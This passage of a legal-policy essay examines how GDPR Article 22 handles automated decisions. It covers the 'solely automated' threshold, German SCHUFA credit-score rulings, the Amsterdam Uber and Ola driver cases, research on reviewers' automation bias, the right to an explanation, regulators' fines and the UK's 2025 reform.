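Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid having to prove necessity or get consent by arguing that an employee made the decision. If a loan officer at Marta's bank sees the software's refusal on a screen and clicks "confirm", then on a literal reading a person made the decision and the bank needs no exemption.

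Having an officer approve a decision with a click costs very little. If officers at the online lender from the earlier example spent 30 seconds instead of 15 minutes on each of its 10,000 daily refusals, the lender would need ten or eleven officers instead of 300, and the cost per refusal would fall from €10 to about 33 cents.

### The regulators' test

The regulators' joint working party warned in its 2018 guidelines that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. It said the article still applies if an employee routinely passes on the software's result without influencing it. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The working party also expected companies to record in their impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage.

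An officer at Marta's bank has no real authority if reversing a refusal takes a manager's written approval that nobody ever gets. The officer's competence is in doubt if they see only the word "refuse" and a number, and can't tell that the software missed Marta's second job. A senior officer who understands the model still fails the test if they don't open Marta's file.

The guidelines set no minimum time for the human review and no expected rate of disagreement, so an officer who reads every file and always agrees with the software seems to satisfy them. The working party's reading of "solely" as "without meaningful human involvement" departs from the word's normal meaning and arguably rewrites the law, but a literal reading would let one click defeat the ban, which the legislators can hardly have wanted. Courts have mostly accepted this argument, but for years they did not apply it to the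 companies that calculate credit scores.

### The lender decides, said the score producers

In January 2014, under Germany's older data protection law, the Federal Court of Justice held that scoring amounted to an automated decision only if a company acted on the score without further examination. If a person used the score as a basis for the final decision, the rule did not apply. SCHUFA reasoned the same way when it told OQ that its clients made the actual decisions.

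In December 2023, the Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision in itself (CJEU, 2023). To determine whether that decision was solely automated, the Court looked only at how SCHUFA calculated the score, and nobody disputed that software did this alone. The lender's staff mattered only for the next condition, whether the score significantly affected OQ. For that condition, the Court considered how strongly the lender draws on the score. A loan officer's signature therefore does not help SCHUFA if loan officers nearly always follow its scores.

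That last point rested on the Wiesbaden court's findings about how lenders behave, and another court could find otherwise. Within two weeks of the Court's ruling, Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring"* that it had left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

SCHUFA used that opening in a case before the regional court in Bayreuth, arguing that it had contractually obliged its clients not to process its scores automatically. This is close to the assurance that TLT expected agencies to ask for. In effect, it lets two companies contract out of Article 22. The people they score are not parties to the contract and have probably never seen it.

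According to LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the claimant had applied to a series of lenders for consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused every time. The judges presumed that lenders who pay for a score rely on it, and thought it highly unusual for anyone in mass lending to re-examine a refusal individually. SCHUFA could have rebutted this presumption, but it offered no evidence of how its clients decided, although it had contracts with them and could have asked. The court ordered it to explain 19 enquiries and pay €3,000 in damages.

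The judgment covers the exemptions in three short paragraphs. The claimant had no contract with SCHUFA, no valid statute authorised the scoring, and nobody claimed that she had consented. An agency that loses the argument about scope may therefore have no exemption to rely on, which helps to explain why SCHUFA fought so hard over scope.

### What German courts asked people to prove

Other courts disagreed with Bayreuth, mainly about evidence. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split between the regional courts, which tended to side with consumers, and the higher regional courts, which wanted specific proof that the score had determined the refusal in the claimant's own case. OLG München (2025) proposed to dismiss a consumer's appeal without a hearing because it considered the appeal hopeless. The higher courts also relied on German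 lending law, which requires banks to consider income and assets as well as scores.

| Court | Date | What the person had to show | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | May 2024 | A general risk that lenders rely on the score | Ban on scoring by software alone | PayTechLaw |
| Munich Higher Regional Court | February 2025 | That the score determined this refusal | Claim failed | PayTechLaw |
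| Bamberg Regional Court | March 2025 | Commercial use of the score, and letters from banks | Ban and €1,000 | PayTechLaw |
| Bayreuth Regional Court | April 2025 | A refusal after an enquiry to SCHUFA | Explanation and €3,000 | LG Bayreuth |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | June 2025 | That the score determined this refusal | Claim failed | PayTechLaw |
| Federal Court of Justice | October 2026 | A score sent, and a refusal soon after | New hearing | Pfitzer |

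The higher courts' standard was almost impossible to meet, because someone like Marta cannot see how the bank used her score.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice settled most of this. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports the case of a man whose scores for enquiries by the same bank implied repayment probabilities from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation for the difference. The judges held that a person need only show that the agency sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after. A court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. The judges based this rule on the EU principle that people must be able to enforce their rights in practice. They also rejected the argument from lending law, because a duty to check income does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

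SCHUFA still formally won the appeal. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the higher regional court in Dresden must rehear four cases because it had treated whether the score harmed anyone as irrelevant. A score that no lender receives has no such effect and stays outside Article 22.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption as a "lightning and thunder" rule, but objects that people get a full account of the scoring only after a loan or a flat has fallen through. This is a fair criticism of the right to information, but a weaker one of the court's reading of Article 22, which has always been about decisions with serious effects.

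In OQ's own case, the Wiesbaden court also ruled against the regulator that had rejected her complaint. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports the court's ruling that the regulator had been wrong in 2020 to accept SCHUFA's general description of its method. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, in VwGH (2026), restated that profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what a third party does.

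### From the scope limit to an exemption

Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026 and holds data on more than 68 million people. Hubrig reports that the new score uses twelve criteria and doubts that they are as transparent as the company advertises. Making a score easier to understand does not make it less automated.

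In April 2026 the German parliament added section 37a, on scoring, to the Federal Data Protection Act as part of a consumer credit law (Noerr, *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed*, 2026). A Bundestag paper describes the section as a reaction to a Court of Justice judgment, intended to be legally secure and friendlier to consumers. It has applied since 20 November. The section is meant to authorise scoring by law under Article 22(2)(b), which would benefit credit agencies by lifting the ban for scoring that meets the section's conditions.

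The agencies can no longer claim that they fall outside the ban, but a valid statutory exemption gives them much of what they had before December 2023, with less legal risk. What people like Marta gain depends on the conditions, and on whether the Court of Justice finds that the new section meets the limits it set in SCHUFA.

### When the bank uses its own software

Suppose Marta's bank runs its own model instead of buying a score, and an officer reads each file carefully but follows the model's recommendation 95 times out of 100. Under the regulators' test, Article 22 does not apply, because a person with authority has reviewed the file. If the same recommendation had come from SCHUFA as a score, the bank would arguably be drawing strongly on it, which would make the score itself an automated decision.

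It's odd that Marta's protection should depend on whether the bank or another company runs the model. Applying the SCHUFA test within a single company could remove this difference, because the model's output would count as the decision whenever it plays a determining role. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to allow this, and a bank's own score can harm an applicant as much as one from another company.

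The better argument is probably against extending SCHUFA to decisions made inside one bank. The gap in protection that worried the Court arises when one company has the information and another makes the decision. Here the bank has the information and makes the decision. If the officer merely rubber-stamps a refusal, it already counts as solely automated under the regulators' test. Extending SCHUFA further would also change "solely" to something like "mainly", which the legislators could have written but did not.

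No court seems to have decided this for lenders. PayTechLaw notes that so far people have sued only SCHUFA, not the banks that use its scores. It advises lenders who don't want the score to play a determining role to assess applications as a whole, document how much weight the score carries, and possibly document human involvement. A bank could follow that advice by changing how it decides or just its paperwork, and the two look alike from outside.

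### The drivers' cases

The most detailed rulings on a single company's human reviewers come from Amsterdam, where Uber and Ola drivers sued for information about the software that managed them.

In March 2021 the district court ruled on three cases. Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to close a driver's account. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers did not contest Uber's description of the team, so the court accepted it without examining what the team did, and found that the decisions were not fully automated.

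Ola's system deducted money from drivers when it classified a ride as invalid, and no employee took part. The court held that these deductions affected drivers significantly and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role. It rejected the drivers' claims about other functions, such as matching them with passengers, because the drivers had not shown a serious enough effect.

A month later, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers dismissed by its software. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated the dismissals as solely automated. But the court gave judgment by default because Uber had not appeared, so this is poor evidence of how a contested case would go.

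The contested answer came on 4 April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three of the March cases. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information. It regarded several processes as automated decisions, including ride allocation and the calculation of prices, ratings and fraud scores. It found that Uber's human involvement in closing the accounts had been little more than symbolic. The team worked in Kraków, far from the drivers, and had not heard their side before closing accounts. Uber also failed to show that its employees were qualified to assess the evidence.

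WageIndicator's *April 2023* records the opposite finding, that humans intervened meaningfully in all cases. That is hard to reconcile with an October 2023 court order that Uber pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) traces the order to the automated dismissal of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

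Uber described much the same team both times. It won in 2021 because the drivers had not disputed the description, and lost in 2023 because the appeal court asked for details. The court only ordered Uber to give the drivers information, which could help them challenge their dismissal but did not reverse it.

### How much the word "solely" has let through

In the published cases, this scope limit has let through far more decisions than the contract and consent exemptions. It kept SCHUFA's scores outside Article 22 for five and a half years after the GDPR took effect, and kept Uber's dismissals outside it for two years after the first judgment. The cases in which a company openly relied on the contract exemption, such as Foodinho, involve far fewer people.

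But the comparison is biased, because published cases rarely involve lawful use of an exemption, while a company that claims to be outside the article can end up in court over the definition. Now that SCHUFA has lost, the new German section should move a very large number of scores from outside the rule to inside an exemption.

The remaining question for banks and employers is whether the person who reviews the software's output actually affects the result.

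### Do reviewers disagree with the software?

People who check a machine's recommendations tend to trust them too much. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it for decades, notably in aviation and medicine.

In an experiment close to Marta's situation, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from software (Gaudeul et al., 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests above fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the software.

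In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor. But the participants had no stake in the hiring, and a manager who has to work with the person hired might take more care.

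In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Researchers attributed this partly to staff lacking time and fearing their superiors. On a literal reading of "solely", all of these profiling decisions were human decisions.

The results are mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. This is reassuring about machines in particular but less so about human review, because a reviewer who defers to any confident adviser has the same effect on Marta.

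*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers better support for human review. A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help staff decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where overruling the tool required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had their own information, from the caller and from official records, to check the score against.

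The hotline staff also considered each report before deciding. By contrast, an officer who shares 10,000 refusals a day with ten colleagues has half a minute to confirm each one, and usually sees only the information the software used. So the evidence suggests that human review can work under conditions a company has to pay for, but there is little evidence that it works when it is designed only to put a name on the file.

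### The reviewer as an excuse

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, in his view, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can introduce a tool that nobody would accept on its own merits by promising that an official will make the final decision, and can then blame the official when the tool gets something wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

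Under Article 22, a bank gains a legal advantage by adding a reviewer, because its refusal then falls outside the rule, even if the reviewer makes no difference to Marta. The regulators' test is supposed to remove that advantage, but it only works if someone checks whether banks meet it.

The critique shows that having a human reviewer is weak evidence that a system is safe, and perhaps a poor reason to exempt it. It does not show that the reviewers should be removed. Without them, the bank's software would still refuse Marta, and an officer who catches one mistake in 200 helps the person affected by it.

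### Proving who decided

A high rate of agreement does not prove rubber-stamping. If officers overrule the software in 1% of cases, they may not be checking its decisions, or it may be right 99% of the time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is hard to establish in a particular system, because for many decisions nobody can identify the correct result that an unbiased reviewer would have reached. The problem is especially hard in lending, because if the bank refuses Marta, nobody ever finds out whether she would have repaid.

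The EU's AI Act does not solve this. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. But the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and research links it to organisation and motivation as well as to design, so a warning from the software's supplier does little for an officer who has to meet a quota.

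Regulators could find better evidence without knowing which applicants would have repaid. They could ask how long officers spend on each file, how often they change a result, and what information they see. A bank could also hide the software's recommendation from its officers in a random sample of files. Suppose officers refuse 70% of a group of applicants when they judge alone, and 98% of a similar group when they can see that the software recommends refusal. The 28-percentage-point difference would measure how far the software, rather than the officer, decides.

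Marta cannot run such a test. The German presumption helps her if an agency sent a score, but if the bank relied entirely on its own model, she has to challenge the bank's account of what its staff did, as the Uber drivers did with Uber's. The reasoning behind the presumption seems to apply here too, since only the bank knows what its officers do. The working party also wanted companies to use their impact assessments to record human involvement, so it would be reasonable for a court to hold a missing record against the bank.

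### What a broad test would cost

If Article 22 covered every decision in which software played a major part, many companies would lose their reason to employ good reviewers. Currently, a bank that pays officers to spend 15 minutes on a file keeps the decision outside the ban. If the bank needed an exemption even with that review, it might as well automate fully and rely on the contract exemption.

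Damages could also be large. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, and if one in a thousand of them won the €3,000 awarded in Bayreuth, it would owe about €204 million. That may be appropriate for a company that breaks the law, but a 2014 Federal Court of Justice ruling supported SCHUFA's position.

The industry's other objection is that excluding data can make scores less accurate. A draft of the new scoring rule excluded whole categories of data, such as addresses. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, argued that excluding statistically relevant data can make predictions worse if nothing else can replace it, and that people already have rights to information and human intervention. Less accurate scores do hurt some applicants, including people with good prospects and short credit histories. But an address predicts repayment partly because of who the neighbours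 are, and Marta can't control that.

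## Do the safeguards attached to the exemptions work?

The main defence of the contract and consent exemptions is that companies using them must protect the people affected. Marta's bank may let software refuse her loan, but Article 22(3) then requires it to offer her a human reviewer, hear her side and let her contest the refusal. If those rights work, it matters less how loosely a court reads "necessary", or whether applicants read the consent terms before agreeing to them.

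### What the bank owes Marta

Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, this reviewer must meet much the same standard as one whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, and must also consider anything the customer supplies. An officer who confirms a refusal every 30 seconds would fail this standard too. The right to express a view lets Marta supply information the software missed, such as her second job.

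The right to contest is vaguer. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither the GDPR nor the guidelines specify its content or form. Marta's reviewer can be a colleague of the people who built the model, and can apply the same lending criteria again. The refusal stands while she waits. Under the GDPR's general deadline, the bank has a month to tell her what it has done about her request, and two more months if the case is complex. That is a long wait for someone who needs a car to get to work, and much worse for a driver who has lost his account and his income.

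Marta also has to ask, so she has to know that software made the decision and that she may object. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey of about 27,000 people in the EU, 41% had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated, while 65% had heard of the right to see their own data. Presumably far fewer than 41% would know how to use the right to have a say.

She also needs to know why the software refused her, or she cannot say anything useful to the reviewer. Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, and for years scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR gives people a right to one. France and Hungary wrote such a right into national law.

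### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025). A woman, called CK in the judgment, had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract and wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good, although the phone company had turned her down as a bad risk.

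CK won early, but the ruling was never enforced. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency went to court, citing trade secrets. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the law. The decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused, saying the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling.

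CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to hand over the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency's answer was true.

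The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough, because few people could follow them. The company cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complex to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, Marta's bank might write that the software would have approved her loan if she had earned €300 more a month.

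The Court tied this duty to the safeguards, reasoning that people cannot properly express a view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. An explanation must therefore be good enough for people to do both, which is a stricter test than whether the bank sent one.

The judgment does less to help people find out whether an explanation is true. CK's agency owes her an account of why the score it gave her differed from the result it used, and she has a separate right to check her own data. But she learned of the difference only because she could compare the phone company's refusal with the agency's letter. If the bank tells Marta that her income was the problem, she can't tell whether it was really her postcode.

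The Court was firmer on trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The company no longer decides alone what it may keep secret, but this helps only someone who has already complained or sued.

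In Privacy Laws & Business (2025), four lawyers at the firm Covington, two of whom had represented the agency, fairly complain that the Court did not elaborate on how companies should describe their procedure and principles. By the time of the ruling, CK had also waited more than five years since winning in the Austrian court.

### Explanations that experts struggle to read

Some banks will probably try to meet the Court's standard with software that generates explanations of other software. State and colleagues tested such tools on legal experts, using a credit application as the example. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six legal professionals gave interviews. One tool gave each factor a number showing how much it had raised or lowered the result. Another kind of explanation used similar cases with a different outcome, which is close to what the Court suggested.

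The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short on information. The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, and found that the experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people use their rights. Nine people are too few for precise conclusions, and a bank could rewrite the output in plain language before sending it. But the experts work on AI and law, so Marta is unlikely to do better with the same material.

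The paper also discusses the conflicting interests of the company and the customer. The bank chooses which explanation to send Marta, but if the explanation helps her win her objection, the bank has to review its decision and possibly make a loan it did not want to make.

### The fines

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery platform Glovo, used software to score its riders, and those with higher scores could choose their working hours first. The Italian data protection authority treated the contract exemption as applying but found that riders had no proper way to reach a person, give their side or contest a score. Six weeks after fining Foodinho, it fined Deliveroo's Italian company over a similar system, which also recorded riders' locations every 12 seconds.

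The first fine did not solve the problem at Foodinho. In October 2022, a 26-year-old rider died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery, and the company then sent him an automatic message closing his account for breaching its terms. The regulator opened a new investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho almost twice as much as the first time, again partly for missing safeguards.

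The two German cases concern credit cards. A Berlin bank's software refused a customer who had a regular high income and a good SCHUFA score. He asked why, and the bank sent him general remarks about its scoring method that had nothing to do with his case. The Berlin regulator found that he could not sensibly contest the refusal because he did not know what it was based on. In Hamburg, a financial company refused several applicants with good credit ratings and did not explain the refusals properly when they asked.

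| Decision | People affected | Fine | Safeguard or explanation at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, Italy, June 2021 | About 19,000 riders | €2.6 million | Article 22(3), among many other breaches |
| Deliveroo, Italy, July 2021 | About 8,000 riders | €2.5 million | Article 22(3), among many other breaches |
| Bank, Berlin, May 2023 | One complainant | €300,000 | Article 22(3), and the duty to explain on request |
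| Foodinho, Italy, November 2024 | More than 35,000 riders | €5 million | Article 22(3), among many other breaches |
| Financial company, Hamburg, September 2025 | Several applicants | €492,000 | The duty to explain on request |

The Italian fines also cover location tracking, excessive data storage and other breaches, so they don't measure what a missing safeguard costs. Even with those breaches included, Foodinho paid only about €140 per rider each time. The Berlin fine equals the cost of three days of reviews at the made-up online lender from the earlier example, if officers spent 15 minutes on every refusal.

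Article 22 does not always make clear whether an exemption still applies when a safeguard is missing. When a statute authorises automated decisions, the safeguards are part of the exemption, so a statute without them does not qualify. For contract and consent, the safeguards are in a separate paragraph, so a bank that ignored Marta's request could argue that it had breached that paragraph but that its refusal was still lawful. The Italian and Berlin decisions fit this reading because they cite Article 22(3) and not the ban in Article 22(1). A company that loses such a case pays a fine and adds a review procedure, but probably keeps using the software.

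### What happens when people ask

The Berlin customer was persistent enough to complain when his bank didn't help him. A few researchers have tested how companies respond to ordinary requests.

For *Shattering one-way mirrors* (2018), Ausloos and Dewitte sent access requests to about 60 online services in the first half of 2017. They concluded that companies mostly handled the requests inadequately, often because staff did not know about the right of access or had no procedure for it. For *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018), Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten had volunteers send more than a hundred requests to organisations that held their data. Many organisations broke the rules, the quality of the answers varied widely, and the volunteers did not think they learned much about how the organisations used their data. Both groups sent their requests before the GDPR applied, when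 fines were low, so compliance may have improved since.

The closest test to Marta's case involved insurers. For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues recruited customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask how their insurer had set their premium. The answers were incomplete. One possible reason is that the language versions of the GDPR differ, so insurers in different countries may have understood the duty differently. The Dutch text requires "useful" information, while the Polish word stresses the information's importance. The Court of Justice has since held that these meanings complement each other, so a company has to satisfy all of them.

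Insurers may also have had a legal reason to answer briefly, because it is doubtful that every premium counts as a decision with a similarly significant effect. There seems to be no comparable test of lenders, although the GDPR itself gives a loan refusal as an example of such a decision. The drivers for the platforms Uber and Ola had to go to an appeal court to get much of what they had asked for.

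### How often do people win?

No regulator seems to publish how many people contest automated decisions under Article 22(3) or how often the reviewer changes the result, and companies have no duty to report either figure. These figures would be the most important evidence of whether the safeguards work.

American health insurance offers a loose comparison. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, must report how often they refuse to approve treatment in advance. KFF, a health research organisation, counted 3.2 million full or partial refusals in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those, so appeals corrected fewer than one refusal in ten.

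Software did not make all of those refusals, and many patients, unlike Marta, had a doctor to argue for them. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so it does not follow that four-fifths of the 2.8 million refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. But some of them presumably were, and an appeal procedure does not correct those.

A lender also saves money when few people object. If 1% of the online lender's 10,000 refused applicants ask for a review each day, the reviews take its officers 25 hours and cost about €1,000. If half ask, the reviews cost €50,000. The lender writes the refusal email, so it decides whether the right to a reviewer appears in the first line or only in a linked privacy notice.

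### Requests that a company may call abusive

People usually learn enough to contest a decision by making an access request. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that people need not give a reason for such a request, and that the first copy is free even if they want it for something other than data protection. The case concerned a patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist.

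The GDPR already lets a company refuse requests, or charge for them, if they are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending this to access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that a recital would also lower the burden of proof, so a company would only have to show abuse to a "reasonable level". According to the commentary, the practical effect is speculative because the person must still have abused the right.

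Some people do abuse it. The recital describes someone who sends a request hoping the company will mishandle it, then demands compensation, and someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A small firm without a lawyer may well pay.

The governments' May draft, published by the Council of the EU, drops the phrase about other purposes and requires the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention". This is much better for people like Marta. But the governments also added an example, a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer facing a lawsuit could try to apply that to almost any request from the employee who is suing. Another new recital would extend the idea of excessive requests to complaints to regulators.

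The draft leaves the safeguards in Article 22 intact, and its new exception to the duty to inform people does not apply to companies that make automated decisions. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) nevertheless argues that the Omnibus as a whole weakens mechanisms central to enforcing the GDPR.

### The effect on workers

In a European Trade Union Institute study, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tried to estimate the practical effect of the proposed amendments. Turki reports that they took four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or a successful claim and worked out how each might have gone under the amendments.

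In one case, six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about matching, pricing and ratings. The researchers concluded that a platform could resist such a request more easily by arguing that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have to make more specific requests about systems they have never seen, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer just to see information their employer already holds.

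This is a thought experiment by an institute with a clear interest in the result, and the governments' wording would support Uber's argument less than the Commission's would. The argument should also be weak whenever a worker asks about an automated decision. According to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest such decisions, which is itself a right under the GDPR. A driver who wants an explanation so he can contest the closure of his account is therefore using it for its main purpose, but a worker who wants old records to prove unpaid overtime is in a weaker position.

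But a platform can delay its answer even with a bad argument. It can refuse, and the driver then has to persuade a regulator or a court that the refusal was wrong, as CK did.

A report on worker data rights by the German foundation FES (2025) cites a European survey in which algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3% of workers. Most of them will never send an access request. The report mainly recommends strengthening collective enforcement through Article 80 of the GDPR, which allows organisations to bring complaints for the people affected and lets member states decide whether organisations may do so without those people asking them to. Mahieu and colleagues found that people learned more by comparing several companies' answers than from a single answer, and a union can make such comparisons more easily than one driver can.

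However, Article 80 covers complaints and lawsuits, not requests for human review. An association can complain about how Marta's bank handles objections, but Marta herself still has to ask for a person to review her application.

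## Do laws with narrower or wider exemptions work better?

Article 22 has two weak points, its exemptions and the word "solely", and the European cases alone don't show which matters more. Other laws treat both differently, which allows a rough comparison. The United Kingdom removed most of the ban and kept the safeguards. The EU wrote a stricter rule for people who work through apps. New York City and California never had a ban, so their laws depend mainly on how they define an automated tool.

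### The United Kingdom drops most of the ban

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and its Article 22 closely matched the original until section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These have applied in full since 5 February 2026.

A company may now let software make a significant decision about someone without showing that a contract requires it or asking for consent. It must tell the person about such decisions and enable them to "make representations", obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

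Software alone still cannot make decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data unless the person explicitly consents, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Companies also cannot automate significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a British list of approved purposes, such as preventing crime, for which they need not weigh the effect on the people concerned.

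If Marta applied to a British bank, its software could refuse her, and the bank would have to give her the safeguards. The bank would need one of the old justifications only if the software used her payments to the clinic.

This changes less for lenders than one might expect, because the ICO had already read the contract exemption loosely. Under its guidance on the old law, *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, an automated decision qualified if it was a targeted and reasonable way of fulfilling a contract, even if it was not essential. The ICO's example was a lender that relied on an automatic credit score.

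The new law makes a bigger difference to companies that will never have a contract with most of the people they assess. The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), discusses an employer that expects many applications and wants software to draw up a shortlist. The ICO rejects the general contract ground because the employer won't hire most applicants, and it doubts that applicants could consent freely. It suggests that the employer rely on its legitimate interests instead, after weighing them against the applicants' interests.

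In the EU, the same employer could not rely on legitimate interests to avoid the ban in Article 22. It would need the contract exemption, which the regulators' working party thought in 2018 might cover this kind of case. British applicants do benefit when the employer relies on legitimate interests, because they keep a right to object that they would lose if it relied on a contract.

The ICO's draft guidance is strict about necessity in principle. A company cannot claim that it needs software merely because it chose to run its business that way, and a use of data does not become necessary for a contract just because the company's standard terms permit it. Speed and consistency are not enough on their own. But in the shortlisting example, the ICO accepts an employer's reasons for using software, which are mainly to save reading time and treat applicants more consistently. Employers' lawyers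 will probably rely on the example more than on the principle.

### What critics of the British law expect

Public Law Project, a legal charity, opposed the change before Parliament passed it. In evidence to the committee examining the bill, it argued that keeping the ban for sensitive data would not prevent discrimination, because software can use other data, such as postcodes, as a substitute. It cited the algorithm that set school-leavers' grades in 2020, which it said marked down disadvantaged students without using any sensitive data.

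The charity also wanted companies to send a personal notice and explanation with each decision. Otherwise, it warned, they could put general information in an obscure privacy notice. If a British bank did that, Marta would have a right to contest its decision but wouldn't know that software had made it. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment would have helped her get an explanation in the EU, but it does not bind British courts.

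Another objection is that ministers can decide by regulation which cases involve meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a significant effect. Both Houses must approve these regulations, so Public Law Project overstated the problem when it feared that ministers would do this without parliamentary scrutiny. But the Houses normally cannot amend the regulations and very rarely reject them, so a minister could probably move a whole category of decisions outside the safeguards without much resistance.

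The Act shows how much the definition matters. For companies, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. For the intelligence services, it is entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An intelligence officer who could intervene but never does would therefore keep every decision outside the rule.

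The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 26/2025* (2025) was milder than the domestic criticism. The European Commission consulted the Board when deciding whether British law still protected people well enough for companies to send personal data there freely. The Board accepted that the safeguards could provide adequate protection, but noted that the new approach had "yet to be tested in practice" and that the limits of the ministers' powers were unclear. The Commission renewed its approval in December 2025.

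### The British evidence so far

The best evidence is about the old law. For its report *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably letting software alone make decisions about candidates, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

The ban still applied throughout that period, so employers needed an exemption. Given the ICO's own reasoning about contract and consent, it is hard to see which one most of them could have used. These employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so they were probably not the worst offenders. The ICO did not fine them. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations, which committed to acting on its recommendations.

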